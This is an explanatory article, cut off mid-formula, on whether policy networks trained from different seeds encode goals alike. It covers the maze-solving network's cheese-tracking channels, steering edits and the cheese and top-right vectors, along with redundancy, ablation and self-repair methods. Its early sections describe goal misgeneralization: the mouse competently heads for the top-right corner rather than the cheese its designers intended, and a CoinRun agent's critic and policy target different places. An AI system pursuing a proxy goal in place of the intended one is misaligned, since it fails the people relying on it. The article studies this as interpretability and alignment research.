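# Goal representations across random seeds: do independently trained policy networks encode the same goal in the same way?

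## What is a goal representation, and what does a random seed change?

A policy network is a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each available action. Researchers usually train such networks by reinforcement learning, in which the network acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more probable. A goal representation is activity inside the network that carries information about a target and that, when altered by an experimenter, changes the network's behaviour accordingly.

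A random seed is the number from which a program derives its "random" choices, such as a network's starting weights, so two networks trained on the same task from different seeds end up with different weights. Little is known about whether they represent the same goal in the same way. The best-known finding of a redundant goal representation comes from a single trained network (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*).

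### The maze network

That network steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At every step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the maze and outputs probabilities for five actions: up, right, down, left and staying put. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

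The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains the network to increase the discounted return, which is the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by γ^t, where t is the number of steps until the reward arrives. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so the reward of 10 for reaching the cheese after 100 steps adds 10 × 0.999^100, or about 9.05, to the return. A second output of the network, the critic, estimates this return from the current picture. PPO makes an action more probable if the return was higher than the critic's estimate and less probable if it was lower, and it limits how much each update can change the probabilities. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated mazes.

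The network has about 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer is a stage of the computation that slides a small grid of weights across its input and writes the results into a new grid, using many different sets of weights in parallel. Each resulting grid is a channel, and the number in one cell of a channel, for a given picture, is an activation. About halfway through the maze network there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 cells, or 32,768 activations. Because the same weights pass over every part of the picture, each channel keeps the picture's layout, so a cell at the top right responds mainly to the top right of the maze. The maze is a grid of 25 × 25 squares, so each cell covers roughly a square and a half in each direction. A channel can therefore work as a coarse map, and Mini and colleagues identified eleven that track the cheese.

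### Three things called "the goal"

People use the word "goal" for three things that don't always match: the reward in training, the target a policy heads for in new situations, and the internal activity that tracks a target.

A trained maze network runs without the training reward, and any influence the reward had remains only in the weights. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward the designer had in mind, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the trained policy appears to optimize in new situations.

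A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows why the intended objective does not determine the behavioural one. In the original game the cheese lies at a random spot, but they changed the game so that it always lay in the upper right corner. In such mazes a policy that seeks the cheese and a policy that seeks the corner take the same path and collect the same reward, so the reward PPO optimises does not distinguish them. When the experimenters then put the cheese in random places, the mouse could still find its way through an unfamiliar maze, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its designer intended.

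More training on the same kind of maze would not have helped, because levels with the cheese in the corner give no training signal that favours the cheese over the corner, however many of them the mouse solves. Levels where the two goals require different paths would have helped. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which describes a similar maze with the top-left corner as the rival target, calls such levels "distinguishing". Most levels with the cheese away from the corner are of this kind.

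The number of distinguishing levels needed seems to depend on the game. In CoinRun, a platform game in which a figure runs right towards a coin, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they moved the coin in just 2% of training levels. In the maze, by contrast, they widened the region in which the cheese could lie, and the policy kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

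The network that Mini and colleagues studied comes from this series. During its training, the cheese was always on a random free square in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. A mouse that went straight to the extreme corner could miss the cheese by a few squares. But a policy that heads for the top right until it is close to the cheese, then turns to the cheese, would get about as much reward in training as one that seeks cheese everywhere.

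Langosco and colleagues point to inductive biases to explain which goal a network learns when more than one fits the reward. These biases are the built-in tendencies of the network and the algorithm to arrive at some solutions sooner than others, and they are expected to favour proxies that are simpler or more frequently rewarded. The same ambiguity can arise between visual features, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses maze targets with a set colour and shape.

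A mouse that misses the cheese might of course have no goal at all. To separate misdirected competence from blundering, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ. The "agent" explanation averages over the reward functions R that something might be pursuing:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R)

The "device" explanation averages in the same way over fixed rules that map observations to actions without any aim. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. On a 20 × 20 grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading straight to the old goal position came from an agent, and about 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. Those paths were scripted, though, and Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable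 in large environments. The hypotheses that the maze networks pursue the corner and the CoinRun networks move right fit the observed behaviour, but other hypotheses may fit too.

The critic and the policy of one trained system can even point to different targets. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's values suggested it would stop.

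The definition of a goal representation has a causal half because a network can encode the goal's position without using it. The maze network's input image shows the cheese, so its early layers carry the cheese's position. Even a network that always sends the mouse to the corner could contain a channel that marks the cheese perfectly. To count as a goal representation, the channel's activity has to steer the mouse. If an experimenter edits the channel so that it marks another square, the mouse should head towards that square. An edit that only disrupts behavior is weaker evidence, since a mouse that starts bumping into walls may have lost its ability to navigate rather than its target.

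### What a seed controls

In a maze experiment, the seed can fix the initial weights, the mazes drawn by the level generator, the actions sampled from the policy's probabilities, and the order in which recorded experience enters the updates. Often a single number sets all of these. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short function that passes one seed to Python and the numerical libraries NumPy and PyTorch, and warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". Runs with the same seed can still differ, because many operations on a graphics processor do not give identical results each time unless the programmer forces them to.

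Reinforcement learning amplifies small differences because the network's actions determine what data it receives next. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on the Atari game Breakout. They first controlled every source of chance, and five runs on the same machine produced identical results. They then let one source vary at a time and trained five networks for each.

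| Source of chance left free | Spread of final scores (standard deviation as a share of the mean) |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Order of recorded experience (minibatches) | 6.7% |
| Graphics processor | 12.4% |
| Exploratory actions | 16.9% |
| Game environment | 37.7% |
| Initial weights | 43.6% |

With only five runs per row, the ranking is uncertain. Nagarajan and colleagues could distinguish variance due to initial weights from variance due to the graphics processor only at a lenient significance level of 0.1. The numbers also measure only scores, so they can't establish whether two networks work the same way internally. Two networks may get the same score through different mechanisms, or different scores because one executes a shared mechanism better.

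Studies that compare seeds do not all vary the same things. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models from ten seeds at each of five sizes, with the seed setting the initial weights and the order of the data. The seed also changes the contents of the training sequences, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses variants of these models that differ only in initial weights or only in data order. Neither design has an equivalent of the sampled actions in a maze, because a language model's outputs do not affect the text it is pretrained on.

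Varying one factor at a time can mislead, because the factors interact. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports on ten sets of initial weights for an image generator, each combined with fifteen draws of data order and training noise. The same initial weights could rank among the best three with one draw and the worst three with another. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found something similar when they measured how well small language-style models generalized after further training on a new task. They crossed the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of those runs. A run's original score predicted neither how its initial weights did with other data orders nor how its data order did with other initial weights. Initial weights may therefore be good only in combination with particular training data orders.

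Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze networks, and Mini and colleagues examined the behaviour of all of them. Each network had its own cheese region, from a single square up to 15 × 15. A difference between two of these networks could come from the region, from chance or from both, so comparing them is not equivalent to comparing fifteen seeds of one task.

### Redundant, distributed and degenerate

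Suppose two channels each mark the cheese's square, and later layers use both. An experimenter zeroes one channel, and the mouse still finds the cheese. The information is *redundant*, meaning that several components carry it, so losing one doesn't necessarily remove it.

If one channel carries only the row of the cheese and another only its column, the location is *distributed*, meaning spread over several components. It is not redundant, because zeroing either channel leaves the mouse without the full location. If eleven channels each carried a full copy, the location would be both distributed and redundant.

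*Degeneracy* concerns mechanisms. One network might trace a route outward from the cheese, while another fills in dead ends until a single corridor remains. Both would move the mouse identically in an ordinary maze. The term comes from biology. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. They cite the genetic code and the immune system as familiar cases and argue that degeneracy is found throughout biology. Redundancy in the biological sense is narrower, since the elements performing the same function must be identical. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* gives the example of a boat, which is redundant if it has twin engines and degenerate if it has sails and oars.

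The difference matters when conditions change. Two identical engines on the boat respond alike to every change, but if the boat has a sail and oars, only the oars work on a windless day. In *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) distinguish the two concepts because structurally different elements may produce different outputs in different contexts. Likewise, two mechanisms in policy networks that agree on every training maze can disagree on a new one.

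Interpretability researchers use "redundant" more loosely than biologists do. Two channels that both track the cheese will generally have different weights, so Edelman and Gally might well call them degenerate rather than redundant. Degeneracy can also hold between whole networks. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two simulated neural circuits that generate the same rhythm with quite different ion channels and synapses.

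### Within one network, and between networks

How many times a network stores its goal is a separate question from whether independently trained networks store it the same way. Every seed might produce a single channel that marks the cheese, at the same depth and in the same format. Or each network might hold a dozen copies of the goal in a format that no other network uses.

Redundancy within a network and similarity between networks also require different evidence. Zeroing channels one by one and in groups can reveal redundancy in a single network, without training a second seed. Comparing networks requires several training runs and a way to match their parts, because channel numbering is arbitrary and channel 55 in one network has no special relation to channel 55 in another. Behaviour cannot replace either test. Langosco and colleagues report that the misgeneralization they saw was consistent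 across multiple seeds, but this finding concerns where the mouse goes, and two networks can send it to the same corner by different means.

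## What was found inside the maze-solving network?

Mini and colleagues published their first results in an online post in March 2023 and a fuller account in a paper that October. They asked when the mouse heads for cheese outside the top-right region, and which activity inside the network makes it do so. For the second question, they focused on the 128-channel layer about halfway through the network.

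In their texts, a "seed" is the number from which the level generator builds a maze, so seed 0 produces maze 0. A result "across 100 seeds" therefore describes a single network in 100 mazes rather than 100 separately trained networks.

### When the mouse goes to the cheese

When the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse went to it in some mazes, went to the top-right corner in others, and reached neither in a few. The informative mazes have a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares and at most one decision square per maze.

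Mini and colleagues ran the policy in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. Always predicting that the mouse would get the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature of a maze a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. With three features, it correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of the mazes held back from the fitting. The features were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. All three had negative weights, so the mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when it was further from the decision square or the top-right corner.

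Most of the improvement comes from the distance between cheese and corner. On its own, this feature reaches 77.3%, while the other two together reach only 75.9%. Dropping either of those two from the full set of three lowers the result by less than one percentage point.

The straight-line distance to the cheese is the surprising feature, because the discounted return depends only on the number of steps. A policy that simply maximised the return would gain nothing by preferring cheese that looks closer but takes just as long to reach. If this feature matters, the network is responding to how near the cheese is in the picture. The evidence for it is weaker than for the others, because the two distances to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects. Mini and colleagues report that their conclusions held on a second set of 10,000 mazes,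 but in the discussion below the post they say that this feature did not predict behaviour in some regressions on that set.

The regression makes it unlikely that the mouse picks its target at random, but it can't show where the network represents the cheese or the corner. It also leaves more than a sixth of the outcomes unexplained. Some of those will be due to chance, because the policy samples its actions from probabilities.

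### Eleven channels that mark the cheese

To find where the network represents the cheese's position, the researchers compared its activations on the same maze with and without cheese and examined the channels that changed. Channel 55 had positive values around the cheese and negative values elsewhere, and when they moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They checked all 128 channels and found eleven that behaved this way: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Based on this count, they call the goal representation redundant.

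The eleven channels were counted by eye, without a threshold or score. This method would miss a channel that encodes the cheese's position weakly or only in combination with others, so eleven may be too few. A channel can also show the cheese clearly but have little influence on where the mouse goes. Even if all eleven were influential, that would not establish redundancy, which here means that the mouse can still find the cheese after losing one of them.

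Two observations in the post bear on that requirement. When the team zeroed channel 55 and inspected dozens of mazes, cheese-seeking became "reliably but subtly" weaker, and nothing else seemed to change. In another experiment, they set the whole channel to −0.2 except for one artificial target. This erased the channel's signal for the real cheese, but the mouse's attraction to the real cheese fell only slightly. Both results would be expected if other channels carried the same information. But Mini and colleagues give no numbers for either result, and they do not report zeroing the eleven channels one by one or in growing groups, which is the usual way to measure redundancy. It is therefore not known whether the mouse would still find the cheese after losing five or ten of them.

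The eleven channels also don't seem to be interchangeable. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze. The team also applied integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each activation contributes to the output, and found signs that later layers use channels 42 and 55 quite differently. In the discussion, they suggest that each channel starts a computation that favours going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. If that is right, the network holds several copies of one fact for different uses, which is closer to degeneracy than to having interchangeable backups. The post presents this as preliminary, and the paper does not take it further.

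### Swapping in activity from another maze

The paper's main test of the channels is resampling. The experimenters run the network on maze B, record the values of the eleven channels, and insert them while the network processes maze A. The other 117 channels keep their values from maze A. If the eleven channels carry only the position of the cheese, the mouse in maze A should behave as if the cheese were where it is in maze B, so its behavior should not change when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

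Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activity with activity from another maze changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels' effect on behaviour depends mainly on the cheese's position and, more weakly, on something else about the maze.

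The 40% is harder to interpret than the 11%. In many mazes, the next step is the same for both cheese positions, so the action would not change even if the eleven channels were the network's only source of the cheese's position. In others, the inserted position was far from the corner and the mouse ignored it, much as it ignores real cheese in such places. The untouched channels may also still carry the true position. The paper doesn't report how often the action changes when the experimenters move the real cheese to the new position, which would be a useful comparison. The test also swaps all eleven channels together, so it can't show whether any one of them would have the same effect alone.

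A second version of the test covered every free square of 30 mazes, not just the decision squares, and measured the average change in the action probabilities. As a control, the experimenters repeated this with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
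| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese makes a difference only in the first row, as the hypothesis predicts. But the difference is 0.38 percentage points, and the paper doesn't report how much these averages vary. The 0.88% is also a problem for the hypothesis, because channels that carried only the cheese's position should have had no effect when that position stayed the same, and these channels changed the output more than the random ones did.

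Mini and colleagues concede that the effect is weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate, and they offer two explanations. The first is that picking channels by eye may have favoured those with a large influence of any kind. A small comparison in the post is consistent with this. Resampling channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% when the cheese was in the same place and 0.31% when it was elsewhere, while resampling a randomly chosen channel, 52, changed them by 0.06% in both cases. The second explanation is that averaging over all squares hides the changes that matter. Most of a maze is corridor, where the sensible step hardly depends on the cheese, so a change at one junction can alter the mouse's route with little effect on the average. The larger contrast at decision squares, 40% against 11%, supports this explanation.

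### Steering with a single activation

If channel 55 carries the cheese's position to later layers, writing a false position into it should redirect the mouse. The experimenters set one of its 256 cells to +5.5, left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged, and ran the rest of the network. In several mazes the mouse went to the area that matched the edited cell instead of to the real cheese. In others the edit did not redirect it.

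The edit is strong. Channel 55 normally takes values of about 0.6 at the cheese, but the experimenters used +5.5, which they chose by trying different strengths on maze 0. The other ten channels could still mark the real cheese during the edit, so one very active channel could outweigh them. The mouse also did not get lost. Mini and colleagues point out that a network that used the cheese to work out where the top right is might have navigated badly when two channels marked the cheese in different places.

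To measure the effect over whole mazes, they took the cheese away and chose each free square in turn as the target. For a target t steps from the start, they computed

P = (π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

where π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives, at square sᵢ, to the step that follows the direct route. This is the geometric mean of the step probabilities, so distant targets don't score lower merely because more steps are needed to reach them.

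In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. This difference grows in relative terms along a route because the step probabilities multiply. With a 0.647 probability of taking the right step each time, the mouse has a 1.3% chance of walking ten steps without deviating, and with 0.695 it has a 2.6% chance. Both chances are low partly because the measure excludes routes with detours.

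Editing channel 55 alone produces most of the effect of editing all eleven channels, which fits the idea that the channels carry overlapping information. The two edits aren't directly comparable, though, because the experimenters tuned the values and used +5.5 for the single channel and +1.0 for each of the eleven. They also found that editing more channels worked better than editing channel 55 alone, even when they gave the single edit a larger value. So the other channels contribute something that a stronger signal in channel 55 does not replace, and the representation is both distributed and at least partly redundant.

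Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, although the paper shows this only in a heatmap and gives no average. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. They may well be right, but the edits are also crude. Real cheese produces a pattern across several cells of each channel, whereas the edit puts one unusual value in one cell. The edits could therefore have been weaker partly because they imitated the signal poorly in the right channels. The experiment does not distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the researchers missed other channels.

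Edits worked best for target squares near the route from the start, in the bottom left, to the top-right corner, and less well the further a target was from that route. They raised the probability of reaching the target at every distance, but when the target was far from the route, the mouse often went to the top right anyway. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers guessed that editing about eleven activations would get the mouse to the top-left corner of the largest mazes half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time, but said nobody had run the statistics.

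### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Another set of experiments changed the whole layer at once. For a given maze, the researchers recorded the 32,768 activations with the cheese present and again with it absent, both times with the mouse at the start. The difference is the "cheese vector". They then added it to the layer's activations, multiplied by a coefficient α, at every later position of the mouse:

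new activations = activations + α · (activations with cheese − activations without cheese)

Subtracting the vector (α = −1) made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the vector (α = +1) had almost no effect. Random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the subtraction was not just damaging the network generally.

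The result is trivial at the starting square, because subtracting the difference gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. As the mouse moves, the activations change but the vector stays the same, so the result is not trivial at other squares.

Adding the vector failed, which counts against the team's first idea, that the vector holds a general desire for cheese that can be turned up or down. A better account is that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one place in the picture. Adding it may do nothing if the network already registers the cheese well. On this account, a vector should also work in any maze with its cheese in the same spot, and this roughly holds. The vector from maze 0 worked in maze 795, where the cheese is in the same position, but not in maze 3. Mini and colleagues found that the cheese generally had to lie within about two squares of its original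 position. In some mazes the mouse behaved just as it does when the cheese is hidden, but in maze 7 it did not, so the account is incomplete.

A commenter on the post by Mini and colleagues suggested that subtracting the cheese should work at almost any layer that is still decoding the picture. Subtracting it from the pixels would erase it from the picture, and subtracting it at the layer halfway through the network may have a similar effect. It is therefore unclear whether such edits can show that the channels encode a motive rather than only a location.

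Zeroing channel 55 weakened cheese-seeking a little, while subtracting the cheese vector from the whole layer nearly abolished it. Later layers receive the picture only through this layer, so they can't recover the cheese's position once its traces here are gone. The contrast suggests that the position is spread redundantly over many channels. It does not establish that the eleven channels hold most of this information, because the vector also covers the other 117. Subtracting only the eleven channels' share of the vector would help to settle this, but the paper does not report that experiment.

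The same layer also contains information about the top-right corner. To build a "top-right vector", the team edited a maze so that a path led to the square in its top-right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. *Maze-solving agents*, a post from the end of March 2023, introduced this vector, and the paper measures its effect. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to head for the top right, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. Mini and colleagues suppose that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner and that the vector raises it. The subtraction result is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because subtracting the vector should then lower the priority. The vector might instead change where the network locates the corner of the maze.

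Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. However, the team did not identify particular channels for the corner. The claim of a redundant representation applies only to the cheese, even though the corner is the target that makes this network a case of goal misgeneralization.

### From a location to a direction

In July 2023 another researcher studied a later part of the same network, the last convolutional layer, whose output goes to the final layers that choose an action. The researcher compared two mazes that differ by a single wall, placed so that the path to the cheese leads up in one maze and right in the other. Channel 121 differed strongly between the two mazes, and its summed activity was high when the path led up. Channel 73's summed activity was high when the path led right. Channels are numbered separately in each layer, so these numbers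 don't correspond to those of the channels above.

When the cheese was inside the training region, a sum above 30 in channel 121 meant that the cheese was almost certainly upwards. The researcher then took 1,000 mazes with the cheese outside the region, again with the mouse on the decision square and the sum above 30. The mouse still went up in about 95% of them, but up usually led to the corner, not to the cheese. Channel 73 gave similar results. In such mazes, when its sum was high, right led to the cheese in 33% of cases and to the corner in 67%.

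An ablation tested whether channel 121 causes the upward steps. In 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up rarely helps, the normal policy reached the cheese 40% of the time, compared with 52% when channel 121 was zeroed. In 3.5% of the mazes, however, the ablation made the mouse miss cheese that the normal policy had reached.

The late channels therefore do not distinguish between the two targets. The same activity pushes the mouse upwards whether the cheese or the corner lies that way, and the format has changed from a map marking a location to a direction to move. This information also seems to be spread across channels. Several channels favour the same direction, and when the researcher zeroed 16 influential channels together, the action probabilities changed considerably but the mouse in the test maze would still have gone to the cheese.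 This experiment is weak evidence because it covers very few mazes and because some of the channels never normally fall to zero, so zeroing them puts the network in a state it would not otherwise reach.

Two networks trained from different seeds might have similar direction channels near the output but encode the cheese quite differently halfway through, so comparing them at only one depth would miss either the similarity or the difference.

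### One network for each cheese region

None of these internal experiments has been repeated on a second network. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze networks, each with a different cheese region, so no two of them differ only in their seed.

Mini and colleagues repeated only the behavioural regression on the sibling networks. They left out the networks trained with 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 regions, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. For each of the other thirteen, they fitted the regression with the same three features on about 550 mazes. In all thirteen, the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or many steps from the decision square. The weight on straight-line distance from the decision square was less consistent. It was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in the network trained with a 14 × 14 region.

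The agreement on two features is some reason to think that this pattern of behaviour is not a fluke of the 5 × 5 network, because the pattern persisted with a new training run and a different region. The agreement is not evidence about channels.

While working on the first post, the team trained a second maze network that would have been suitable for comparison. They used it to reproduce the results of Langosco and colleagues and showed its reward curve, but reported no search for cheese-tracking channels in it. No such search in another seed appears to have been published since. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the nearest follow-up, applies the approach to an agent for the game Heist, so both the environment and the network are different.

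## How is redundancy measured inside one network?

Finding several channels that track the cheese, such as the eleven in the maze network, does not show that they are redundant. The channels may be copies of one another, they may be parts of one code that later layers need in full, or later layers may ignore some of them. Their activity can follow the cheese in all three cases.

Researchers who study language models face the same problem with attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that tended to be active on the same inputs, then zeroed a group to see whether the model's predictions got worse. They got worse in two models of a standard design. In a third model, which routes each word through a few of its many specialised sub-networks, the grouping was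 clearly better than chance, but zeroing the group improved the predictions. Xu points out that heads can be active together merely because they share an input, or because they all add a similar signal that the rest of the model cancels.

### Probes and ablations

Necessity and sufficiency distinguish these cases. A set of components is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is *sufficient* if it can produce the behaviour when no other component supplies the same information. In a redundant network, several separate sets are each sufficient, so none of them is necessary.

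The easiest test uses probes, which are simple classifiers, and requires no intervention on the network. The experimenter trains one probe to read the cheese's square from a single channel, then trains others on pairs and larger groups of channels. If every channel alone gives the square as accurately as all of them together, the information is duplicated. If single channels do badly and the group does well, the channels encode the square jointly. But a probe only shows what information is available, and the policy may not use it.

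To test whether the network uses a channel, the experimenter ablates it. If the mouse then misses the cheese, the channel was probably necessary. If nothing happens, the channel may be useless or it may have a backup. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove by construction that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same influence on the output when nudged and the same ablation effect. In that case, no score computed from these quantities can distinguish them.

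Ablating several components together can reveal redundancy. The standard example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the right name. Gong and colleagues report that ablating all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, measured in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Eight backup heads make up most of the loss. Ablating the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

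Larger ablations don't always do more damage, though. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that ablating all 144 heads in the same model did less damage than ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit. Interpreting a joint ablation therefore requires comparing it with ablations of other sets of heads.

### Two duplicate channels

Single ablations fail when channels are redundant. Suppose channels A and B both have the value 1 at the cheese's square, and a later layer computes max(A, B), which is 1. Zeroing either channel alone leaves the result at 1, so single ablations give each channel a score of zero, even though zeroing both reduces the result to 0.

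The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, gives a different answer. It adds the components one at a time, records how much each one raises the result, and averages over all possible orders. Whichever of A and B comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each channel gets a Shapley value of ½.

Now suppose the later layer averages the channels instead, computing (A + B)/2. Zeroing either channel lowers the output by ½, and each channel's Shapley value is again ½. The Shapley values are also ½ if the layer takes the smaller of A and B, so that both channels are needed.

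| Later layer computes | Loss from removing A | Gain from restoring only A | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(A, B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| (A + B)/2 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| min(A, B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The Shapley value correctly gives a duplicate channel some credit, but it can't be used to identify the channel as a duplicate. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Roccotelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that such scores average over contexts and so mix up unique, redundant and purely joint contributions.

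Comparing removal with restoration does distinguish the three cases. "Restoring only A" means starting from a run without the cheese signal and putting back A's normal value. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the three rows of the table as OR, ADDER and AND gates. It shows that methods based on removal cannot recover complete OR gates, and methods based on restoration cannot recover complete AND gates. Most methods for finding circuits use removal, so they tend to miss duplicates.

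Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a component's interaction as the effect of removing it minus the effect of restoring it. For A, the interaction is −1 with the maximum, 0 with the average and +1 with the minimum. The backup heads in GPT-2 small have negative interactions, as expected for duplicates. The choice of test can matter a lot. On a grammar task whose two prompts differ by one word, removal and restoration rank the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the Mary-and-John task in the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation falls to 0.15.

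The result also depends on where the experimenter measures the loss. Suppose the mouse turns towards the cheese whenever the averaged signal is above 0.4. Zeroing A halves the signal to 0.5, so the mouse still turns. The two averaged channels are redundant if the experimenter measures the mouse's route, but measuring the signal shows a loss of half.

Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring how much a component's ablation effect grows after another set of components is removed. In the network that takes the maximum, B's effect grows from 0 to 1 when A is removed, while an irrelevant channel's effect stays at 0. In the Mary-and-John circuit, this measure ranked a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation and 50% for chance. The method requires a known primary set to remove, and the gain disappeared when the experimenters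 removed the wrong set.

### Resampling and the smallest sufficient set

In the network that takes the maximum, zeroing A has no effect because B still marks the cheese. Resampling gives A the values it has in another maze, where the cheese is elsewhere, so A and B mark different squares. Both marks reach the later layers of this network at full strength, and the mouse may go toward either square, so resampling A can have a large effect.

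If resampling a set of components reliably makes the behaviour follow the other input, the set is sufficient to carry the variable. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, turn this into a number. For a set S, they replace its activations with those from a "donor" input and record how often the output is the one that the donor calls for. This is the success rate μ(S). The smallest sufficient set is the set with the fewest components for which

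μ(S) > τ

where τ is a threshold chosen by the experimenter, such as 0.9.

The smallest sufficient set can have two members whether or not the network is redundant, so its size does not give the number of copies. If channels A and B are duplicates, replacing only A leaves B marking the old square, so success may require replacing both. If one channel encodes the row and another the column, success also requires replacing both, although neither is a copy of the other.

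A complementary test keeps one set intact and ablates everything else that might carry the variable. A duplicate passes this test on its own, but the row channel fails without the column channel. If several non-overlapping sets each pass, the network has at least that many usable copies. Chen and colleagues similarly note that one path through each OR gate in a circuit is enough to reproduce the model's output, but a complete description must include every path.

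Eleven channels have only 2,048 subsets, so an experimenter could test every one. Searching a whole network is much harder. He and colleagues need only one working set of three components to show that at most three suffice, but to show that no smaller set does, they have to rule out every single component and every pair. In the larger language models they examined, this took about a thousand interventions for all single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 for all pairs.

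A search over many sets also tends to select some that score well by chance. He and colleagues set the threshold half a percentage point above the true success rate of the best set, so no set should have passed. When they scored every candidate on the same 100 prompts, at least one set appeared to pass in 38% of cases. With 2,000 prompts, this still happened in 16% of cases. A result near the threshold needs a fresh sample of inputs or a statistical test that accounts for the search.

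A check that takes less compute is to remove the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this for circuits that represent whether something is alive. In four models, the second search found almost nothing that worked. This is evidence against a compact backup, but the paper notes that the search could have missed a much larger, more spread-out one.

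### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

When an experimenter removes a component, later parts of the network may change their output and hide the loss, an effect called self-repair. In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues described backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would favour networks with spare components.

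In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, which rules out dropout as a general explanation. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's preferred answer. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the preferred answer also lowered it less. When they ablated middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

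Only one of these changes is evidence of a backup. Suppose a component adds 1 to the score of an answer, and a later layer always subtracts 70% of what the component added. Removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though the network has no backup for the component.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the size of the effect with

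change in score ≈ −(direct effect of the component) + self-repair

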